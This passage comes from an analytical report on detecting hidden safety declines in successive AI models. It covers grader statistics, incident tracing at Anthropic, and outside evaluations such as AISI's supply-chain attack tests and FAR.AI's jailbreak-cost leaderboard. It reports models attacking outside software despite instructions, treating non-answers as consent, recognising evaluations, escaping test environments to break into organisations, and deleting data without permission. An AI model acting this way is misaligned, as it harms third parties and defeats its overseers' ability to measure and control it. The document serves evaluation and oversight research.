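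| October 2025 | Weekly users with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% | Describes users, not answers |
| October 2025 | Reduction in inadequate answers about self-harm and suicide | 65% | Gives no starting rate |
| March 2026 | GPT-5.4 answers that would break the harassment policy | 46.6 per 100,000 | A forecast that ignores filters |

Without a starting rate, a reader can't tell whether inadequate answers about self-harm fell from 20% to 7% or from 1% to 0.35%. The October figures do allow a rough comparison between tests and actual use. Inadequate answers in conversations about psychosis, mania and similar conditions fell by 89% in OpenAI's automated tests and by an estimated 65% in real use. The corresponding reductions were 61% and 65% for self-harm, and 94% and about 80% for emotional reliance. For two of the three topics, the reduction in tests was larger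 than the estimated reduction in real use.

### Grading errors when failures are rare

Even an accurate grader can hide an increase in a rare harm. Suppose 100 of a million answers are real failures, and the grader catches 90% of them but also flags 0.1% of safe answers. It will flag about 90 real failures and 1,000 safe answers. If the number of real failures doubles to 200, the total flagged rises only from about 1,090 to 1,180, an increase of 8%. OpenAI compares the problem to screening for a rare disease, where an accurate test can still flag more healthy people than sick ones.

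If the grader's error rates are known, the developer can correct for them. For a reported rate r, a detection rate s and a false-alarm rate a, the estimated true rate is

f = (r − a)/(s − a).

But the false-alarm rate has to be known extremely precisely. In the example, if the rate were 0.11% rather than 0.1%, the corrected estimate would be more than twice the true rate.

Having people check the flagged answers is safer. Reviewers would need to read only about 1,090 answers out of a million to remove most of the false alarms. Their judgement is also imperfect, since the clinicians who rated ChatGPT's answers for OpenAI agreed only 71% to 77% of the time. Checking flagged answers also can't reveal failures that the grader missed, and a new version may fail in ways that the grader's instructions don't describe. Williams and colleagues therefore also ran an automated search for unfamiliar kinds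 of misbehaviour.

OpenAI warns that later estimates may not be comparable with its October figures because its definitions and methods will change. Regrading stored conversations would make the estimates comparable, if privacy rules allow the company to keep those conversations.

### When the mix of users changes

A shift towards safer requests can also hide a decline in safety. In this invented example, the new version does worse on both kinds of request, but its overall failure rate is lower.

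| Kind of request | Share of use, before | Share of use, after | Failure rate, old version | Failure rate, new version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 90% | 95% | 0.10% | 0.12% |
| Risky | 10% | 5% | 2.0% | 2.4% |
| All | 100% | 100% | 0.29% | 0.23% |

Reweighting corrects for this by applying the new mix to the old version's failure rates. The old version would have failed on 0.95 × 0.10% + 0.05 × 2.0% = 0.195% of the new requests. The new version fails on 0.234%, which is 20% more.

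Reweighting corrects only for differences that the developer can identify and record. If risky requests become subtler but the developer still counts them as the same kind, the new version will look worse than it is. Reweighting is also unreliable when a rare kind of request becomes common, because the result then depends heavily on a few old conversations. If the share of such requests grows from 0.1% to 5%, each old conversation of that kind counts 50 times.

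A developer can avoid most of these problems by leaving a small, randomly chosen group of users on the old version for a while. Both versions then receive the same mix of requests at the same time. For a rare harm, though, the group would have to be large enough to provide those 235,000 answers, and its users would miss any safety improvements in the new version.

### Tracing the cause: three faults at Anthropic

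The best public account of how a developer traced a decline is about the quality of Claude's answers, not their safety. Three overlapping faults in Anthropic's serving software lowered that quality in August and September 2025.

| Fault | Began | Effect | Correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Routing error | 5 August | Some requests to Claude Sonnet 4 went to servers configured for very long inputs | New routing from 4 September |
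| Misconfigured servers | 25 August | Unlikely tokens became probable, so Thai or Chinese characters appeared in English answers | Rollback on 2 September |
| Compiler bug | 25 or 26 August | The program sometimes dropped the most likely token | Rollbacks on 4 and 12 September |

The routing error at first affected 0.8% of requests to Sonnet 4. On 29 August, a routine change in how Anthropic spread traffic between servers made the error much more common, and in the worst hour, on 31 August, it affected 16% of Sonnet 4 requests. A user whose request went to the wrong kind of server was likely to have the next message sent to the same server, so some people had repeated problems while others had none, and their reports seemed to contradict each other. About 30% of Claude Code users in this period had at least one message sent to the wrong kind of server.

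Anthropic had run benchmarks and safety evaluations, made spot checks and released changes to small groups first. The evaluations didn't detect the decline, partly because Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes. Small faults are also hard to detect. A fault that affects 0.8% of requests can raise the overall failure rate by at most 0.8 percentage points, which is hard to distinguish from chance in a test of 1,000 prompts. A test that bypassed the live routing could not have found the routing error.

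Engineers also had trouble seeing the faulty answers because Anthropic's privacy controls limit when they can read conversations, especially ones users have not reported. Complaints rose sharply on 29 August, but the company did not immediately connect them with that day's traffic change, because it had no clear way to link reports to recent changes.

User reports helped to separate the faults. Foreign characters in English answers pointed to an error in how the servers generated tokens, and Anthropic has since added a check for unexpected characters. The compiler bug was harder to find because it depended on unrelated operations and even on whether debugging tools were running. A temporary fix from December 2024 had hidden it until engineers removed the fix, believing they had solved the underlying problem. They eventually isolated the bug in a short program that gave correct results on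 ordinary processors but wrong ones on Google's TPU chips.

Undoing a change can confirm a suspected cause, but when several faults overlap, a successful rollback may leave some users with the same complaint. Anthropic rolled back the code behind the compiler bug for Claude Haiku 3.5 on 4 September, but did not do so for Opus 3 until 12 September, after further reports. It also rolled back the code for Sonnet 4, although it had been unable to reproduce the bug there. Anthropic's public log of the incident, *Model output quality* (2025), shows that the company added Opus 3 to the list of affected models only ten minutes before announcing fixes for every known cause.

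Anthropic promised to run quality evaluations continuously on its live systems, but Claude Code still had quality problems in spring 2026. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* describes three changes behind them. First, the company reduced how long the model reasons by default. Then a bug repeatedly deleted the model's earlier reasoning in sessions that had been idle for more than an hour, which made the model forgetful and repetitive. Finally, a new line in the system prompt limited the length of answers. Each change affected different users at different times, so together they looked like a general decline.

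The deletion bug had passed code reviews and automated tests, and two unrelated experiments kept engineers from reproducing it. To find the problem with the prompt, Anthropic used ablation, removing one line at a time and repeating the tests. It used a broader set of evaluations than before release, which showed the 3% drop. Ablation gives much stronger evidence of a cause than timing alone, but it can miss harm that arises only when several lines act together.

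Developers can also use replays to narrow down the cause of a rise in unsafe answers. Williams and colleagues ran GPT-5.4 on conversations from its own deployment and compared the failure rates with those in live use. Because the model and the kinds of conversation were the same, differences in the rates came mainly from the model's surroundings, such as tools that behaved differently in the replay. They then compared these results with replays of older conversations to isolate the effect of a change in the mix of conversations. For GPT-5.4, differences in the surroundings caused the largest forecasting errors.

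### User complaints as a signal

At Anthropic, complaints revealed declines in 2025 and 2026 that the company's tests had missed, though the complaints looked like ordinary feedback at first. A developer can make a real rise easier to see by counting complaints per million conversations, separately for each model and platform, and plotting the rates on a CUSUM chart. But news coverage can cause a burst of complaints without any new fault, so an alarm should lead to a test before any rollback.

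Complaints are a less reliable guide to safety than to quality because people report what annoys them. A programmer is likely to complain about stray Chinese characters in generated code. Someone who asks for dangerous instructions and gets them has no reason to complain, and neither does someone who enjoys being flattered, as many users of GPT-4o apparently did in April 2025. The victim of a scam written with a chatbot may never have used the chatbot.

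Users are more likely to complain about an unnecessary refusal than about an answer the model should have refused to give. A developer that adjusts its system mainly in response to complaints could therefore make it less safe while complaints fall. Random samples of unreported conversations would reveal this bias, but privacy rules make those conversations the hardest to examine.

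## Independent re-measurement

A developer has the best records for finding a decline in safety, but it also benefits when nobody finds one. Even a developer acting in good faith can miss a decline, because the people who write its tests may overlook the same things as the people who build the system. Outside measurements help with both problems, as long as the outsiders are really independent.

### What independence requires

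Independence is a matter of degree, and it depends on the answers to five questions:

- Who pays? An evaluator that hopes for another contract has a reason not to displease the developer.
- Who chooses the test items? A developer that supplies them can leave out topics on which its system does badly.
- Who grades the answers? A lenient grader can hide failures that the items bring out.
- Who controls access? The developer usually decides which version an evaluator gets, for how long and with which safeguards.
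- Who decides on publication? A developer with a veto can keep bad results private.

A developer that controls which test results are published can bias the record even when every evaluator is honest. Suppose a system fails 3% of the time and five firms each test it on 1,000 items. The measured failure rates will differ by chance, and the lowest will be about 2.4% on average. If the developer pays for all five tests and publishes only the best result, it will understate the failure rate by about a fifth on average. It can prevent this bias by committing, before the tests begin, to publish every result.

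Limited access can make even a striking result hard to interpret. Apollo Research had three days to test a near-final version of GPT-6 Astra for deception and sabotage, and could read the model's reasoning on two of them. In one task, according to OpenAI, Astra falsified data labels in 17 of 10,000 runs, while GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 36 of 100. But at one of the highest reasoning settings, Astra's reasoning mentioned being evaluated in 41.1% of samples. Because of these mentions and the short testing period, Apollo doesn't regard the low rates of misbehaviour as substantial evidence about Astra's alignment. Apollo also couldn't read Sol's reasoning, so it could compare the 41.1% figure only with GPT-5.5's, which was 27.7%.

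An evaluator that stops too early can judge a product safer than it is. In 2025 the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) looked for security flaws in ChatGPT Agent, a product that carries out tasks on a computer. It had early access and later tested the released system. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) reports that CAISI found two flaws it first thought attackers couldn't use. Further analysis showed that they could, with a success rate of about 50%.

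### Repeating a test, replacing it and counting harm

Outsiders can rerun the developer's test, write a new test of the same property, or count the harms the system causes in use. Each method can expose different kinds of hidden decline.

| Method | What it can expose | What can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Rerunning the developer's test | An error in the published figure, selective reporting, or a change in the service since the test | Fixes fitted to the items, mistakes by the grader, and topics the test leaves out |
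| Running a new test | Fixes fitted to the old items, a lenient grader, and losses in groups that the old test left out | A difference in difficulty between the two tests |
| Counting harm in use | Failures anywhere in the system, including ones nobody thought to test for | Harm that nobody notices or reports, and changes in how many people use the system and for what |

A new test is most informative when it is also run on an early version of the system, as a bridging run. Neither rerunning an old test nor using a new one solves the problem of models that recognise when they are being tested.

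Counting harm does not have that weakness, and the victim may notice the harm first. In July 2026 the software platform Hugging Face disclosed a break-in by autonomous AI agents. OpenAI later confirmed that the agents had escaped from one of its own evaluations, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026). One incident can reveal a failure that no test has measured, but it can't show whether failures are becoming more common. Even if reported incidents rise from 10 to 15, the rate per use falls by a quarter when use of the system doubles.

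### The British test of GPT-6 Astra

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research organisation, produced the best-documented outside comparison of successive versions. *Evaluating Whether GPT-6 Astra Performs Unsanctioned Supply-Chain Attacks* (Souly, Fronsdal and colleagues, 2026) studied whether models attack outsiders without being asked. A supply-chain attack targets software that other programs depend on.

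The team wrote 100 scenarios, each a hard cybersecurity exercise in which earlier attempts had failed and internet access seemed to be available by accident. The instructions listed the networks the model was allowed to attack. Other language models simulated everything the tested model could reach, so no attack could do real harm. The team ran each scenario five times. Language models graded the results using instructions from the researchers, and people checked the grading.

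GPT-6 Astra tried to insert malicious code into an outside project in 29.2% of runs, compared with 6.3% for GPT-5.6 Sol. GPT-5.5 never did, but the team tested it on fewer scenarios. The difference between Astra and Sol is too large to be chance, at more than four standard errors even if the five runs of each scenario count as a single observation. Some runs ended before the model could get further, so the rates might have been higher with more time.

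The rate depends heavily on the details of the test, as the results for Astra show:

| Test of Astra | Instructions list the permitted targets | Instructions are more explicit about what is off limits |
|---|---|---|
| Earlier version of the test | 60 of 499 runs (12%) | 2 of 500 (0.4%) |
| Later version, all scenarios | 29.2% | not reported |
| Later version, the ten scenarios that most often led to attacks | 26 of 50 (52%) | 4 of 49 (8%) |

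OpenAI published the figures in the first row in its system card on 3 September, 25 days before AISI announced its own results. In between, AISI made the simulation more realistic. Readers who saw only the two headline figures could have concluded that Astra had become more than twice as dangerous in a month, although the change to the test probably caused most or all of the increase.

The headline of Help Net Security's article is based on the last cell of the table. Astra did attack despite an explicit instruction, but in only four of 49 runs (95% Wilson interval about 3% to 19%), and in scenarios chosen because they produced the most attacks.

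In the same ten scenarios, Astra asked for permission in 82% of runs, whereas the two older models never asked. It always got an automatic reply telling it to use its best judgement. Although this didn't answer its request, Astra treated the reply as consent and went ahead in 44% of runs.

Souly and colleagues consider the main limitation to be that models can recognize the simulation. Astra questioned more often than the older models whether its surroundings were real, and sometimes gave that doubt as a reason to attack. This may explain part of the increase, but the team can't say how much. They still count the attacks as failures to follow instructions, whether or not the model believed its targets were real.

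### What the missing classifiers mean

AISI switched off the safety classifiers that OpenAI uses to block cyberattacks to measure the model's own tendencies. AISI thinks the classifiers would probably have stopped much of the behaviour. The results are therefore evidence that the underlying model got worse in this respect, but not that customers were using a more dangerous product.

If p is the share of runs with an attack when the classifiers are off, and b is the share of those attacks that the classifiers block, then

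rate in the product = p × (1 − b).

If the classifiers block the same share of attacks for both models, Astra remains 4.6 times as likely to attack as Sol. Astra's product would be safer only if its classifiers let through less than about 22% of the share that Sol's let through. Rerunning the same scenarios with the classifiers on would test this.

The result matters even if the classifiers work well, because it shows how much the product depends on them. A test of the complete product could show no decline while the model behind the classifiers becomes more dangerous. A later bug or a looser threshold would then do more harm than the same fault would have done with the older model.

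### Why OpenAI's own comparison points the other way

OpenAI describes Astra as better aligned than Sol. It took 54,218 tasks from its employees' work with Codex and had both models carry out the next step of each in a simulation. A monitoring program flagged serious misbehaviour, such as deleting data without permission, in 34 of Astra's runs and 73 of Sol's, a larger difference than chance would normally produce.

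Both results can be right. OpenAI's tasks represent ordinary programming, while AISI looked for situations likely to provoke an attack. If AISI's scenarios made up a share w of all tasks, and the two tests counted equally serious behaviour, Astra would misbehave more often overall when

0.063% × (1 − w) + 29.2% × w > 0.135% × (1 − w) + 6.3% × w,

which is true when w is above about 0.3%, or one task in 320. The two tests don't count quite the same behaviour, so this is only a rough guide, but it shows how a small share of difficult tasks could reverse the comparison.

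OpenAI deserves credit for including AISI's unfavourable findings in its own card. AISI has since done a similar evaluation of another company's model, described in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (2026). It used 100 simulated scenarios to measure the same kind of attack, again with the classifiers off. If AISI keeps the scenarios and grading fixed, it could build a record across developers and versions that no developer controls.

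### A leaderboard for jailbreaks

FAR.AI, a non-profit research organisation, has started regularly comparing how well safeguards resist misuse. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) reports results for four leading models, which FAR.AI tested under identical conditions. For each model, FAR.AI estimated the cost of finding a universal jailbreak, meaning one that works on more than three-quarters of the harmful requests in an area such as biological or cyber attacks.

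FAR.AI jailbroke Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro for under $300 each, and for $24 in Grok's weakest area. It found no universal jailbreak for Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol, and estimates the cost for those two at more than $14,000. Sol did very well in this test, which measures resistance to malicious users, but it sometimes attacked outsiders in AISI's test, which measures whether a model stays within limits during a difficult task.

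A program assembled 1,000 of the attacks at random from published techniques. Of these, 63 were universal jailbreaks for Grok and 18 for Gemini. None were for Sol, but that result is still compatible with a success rate of up to about 0.4%, or one random attack in 260.

FAR.AI plans to update the leaderboard with each major release, so it could reveal a decline from one version to the next. But it might not show a decline in one of the strongest models. If the cost of breaking a model fell from $1 million to $20,000, a search that stopped at $14,000 would find nothing either time. The leaderboard would also miss smaller updates between major releases.

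FAR.AI also intends to revise its standard as attacks improve. A lower attack cost next year could mean weaker safeguards or better attacks, and FAR.AI would have to run the new attacks on the older models to find out which. Developers can also prepare for the techniques the standard lists, so a better score may partly reflect fixes for those techniques.

### Retesting Grok after an announced fix

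Outsiders can also check whether a fix works. In January 2026, after widespread criticism, X and xAI announced that Grok would stop making sexualised images of real people. Their statement, quoted in Bloomberg's *XAI Blocks Grok From Making Sexualized Images of Real People* (2026), referred to measures that prevent "the Grok account" from editing such images. People use that account to access Grok publicly on X, but they can also use Grok as a separate chatbot.

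Reuters' *Despite new curbs, Elon Musk's Grok at times produces sexualized images* (2026) describes how nine reporters then tried a series of prompts. Grok still produced sexualized images, even when the reporters said the people in them had not consented. Grok's public account no longer produced the same flood of images, according to the Irish Examiner's *Grok still produces sexualized images*, but the chatbot continued to comply. Retesting only the public account would have made the fix look much more complete than it was.

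Particle.news' *New Tests Find Musk's Grok Still Generates Non-Consensual Sexualized Images*, an aggregator's summary, reports that Grok produced such images for 45 of 55 prompts in the first round and 29 of 43 in a second. The fall from 82% to 67% could easily be chance. Both rounds came after the announcement, so they can't show how much the restrictions had helped. The summary also reports that systems from OpenAI, Google and Meta refused comparable requests, which suggests that effective restrictions were possible.

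The reporters paid for their own work, chose the prompts, judged the images and decided what to publish. They used the product as any customer would, which avoids the problem of special access. But their sample was small, and they had no way to find out why the chatbot still complied. The Independent reports that xAI answered detailed questions with the stock reply "Legacy Media Lies".

### Contracts, special access and leaked items

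A developer's terms of service can discourage outsiders from testing. Of the nine developers that Abraham and Bucknall examined, six have terms that may restrict benchmarking. Cohere explicitly prohibits benchmarking in connection with competitive purposes. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Mistral and xAI forbid using their services to build competing products, and they could try to apply that restriction to a benchmark. Together AI, which hosts models, also prohibits benchmarking.

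The figure of six reflects what the contracts might allow companies to do, not how often they have stopped a safety test. Abraham and Bucknall give only one example, a dispute between competitors in which Anthropic withdrew OpenAI's access to Claude in July 2025. Press reports listed benchmarking among Anthropic's concerns. A small research group may still decide that testing is too risky. Disclosure and openness to testing don't always go together. Cohere, for example, earned the largest share of the available points for transparency.

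Abraham and Bucknall propose a legal safe harbour that would protect people who test in good faith for research, auditing or public policy. To qualify, testers might have to disclose their methods, have no commercial purpose and notify the provider within a set period. It would be better to give notice after the test, because a provider that knows about a test in advance could treat the tester's account differently.

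Special access removes the contractual obstacle, but the tested system then differs from the product. AISI could read Astra's full reasoning and switch off its classifiers. Customers can test the real service, but they can't do either of these things, so they can't separate the model from its filters. Evaluators need both kinds of access and a chain of custody to find out whether the model or the filters have changed.

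Outside tests also lose value when their items leak. The FORTRESS leaderboard from Scale Labs, which measures harmful answers and unnecessary refusals, keeps some of its prompts private for this reason. AISI published five randomly chosen examples from its test of Astra, which lets readers judge whether the scenarios are fair but also gives developers material to train on. Because the other 95 scenarios are unpublished, a developer that fitted its model only to the five examples would gain little. But a detailed public description of the test makes it easier to prepare a model for this type of test, which may be good or bad depending on whether the model learns to respect limits in general or only in similar scenarios.

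### The developers' case for limits

Developers have a serious argument for controlling access to powerful models, because outside testers can have accidents. In July 2026, AISI was testing seven models in 122 runs on simulated networks when some of the models took unsanctioned action against real people and organisations. AISI had turned on live internet access and switched off the classifiers. OpenAI says the instructions did not explain how the agents could use the internet, and AISI identifies this as a possible cause. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took two of the unsanctioned actions.

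An outside evaluator with weak security can therefore cause the harm it is trying to measure. OpenAI has said it will recommend security controls to outside testers, and AISI has described changes to its own systems. This risk is a reason to require strict security from everyone who runs such tests, rather than to leave the tests to developers. The Hugging Face break-in began in OpenAI's own evaluation, and Anthropic's models broke into three organisations during Anthropic's. The concern applies little to tests of ordinary chatbot answers, which don't require live internet access or a model without safeguards.

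People may also misread the results. In December 2026, AISI reported that GPT-6 Astra and its successor GPT-6.2 Astra had taken over a simulated company network in every completed run, while GPT-5.6 Sol had always failed. But Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) notes that the models' safeguards were off, no security staff responded to the attacks, and a configuration error gave the models a better starting position than AISI had intended. An official at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre warned against taking the test as proof that AI can reliably break into any well-defended organisation.

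TRT Haber's *OpenAI'ın yeni yapay zeka modeli İngiltere'nin en gelişmiş siber testini beş saatte* reported that GPT-6.2 Astra needed 5 hours and 18 minutes and about $50 for the cyber test. These figures presumably come from an unusually fast run, since the model's median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168. OpenAI replied that AISI had tested a pre-release version and that the public product has stricter safeguards.

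That reply may well be correct, but a reader can't check it without a test of the released product. Evaluators could prevent much of the confusion by publishing results with the safeguards on and off, side by side. The results with safeguards on would describe the risk to the public, and comparing them with the other results would show how much of the protection comes from the safeguards.

### Voluntary access and its limits

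OpenAI gives AISI and CAISI access under voluntary agreements. When it announced stricter controls for Astra in August 2026, it promised to let government agencies and "select" safety organisations test the model's capabilities. Voluntary access has produced useful results, including some that reflect badly on the developer, but the developer chooses which organisations to invite and can end the arrangement.

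Testing done mostly around a release also misses later changes. On 29 September, the day after AISI announced its results for Astra, OpenAI updated Astra's system card to describe a new product called dots, which are agents that use Astra and run all the time. Dots may well be safe, but AISI's simulated exercises and OpenAI's simulations of programming work are weak evidence about them. An access agreement that covered hidden degradation would let the evaluator test new products and updates as they come out, keep an older version for comparison, and publish the results without the developer's approval.
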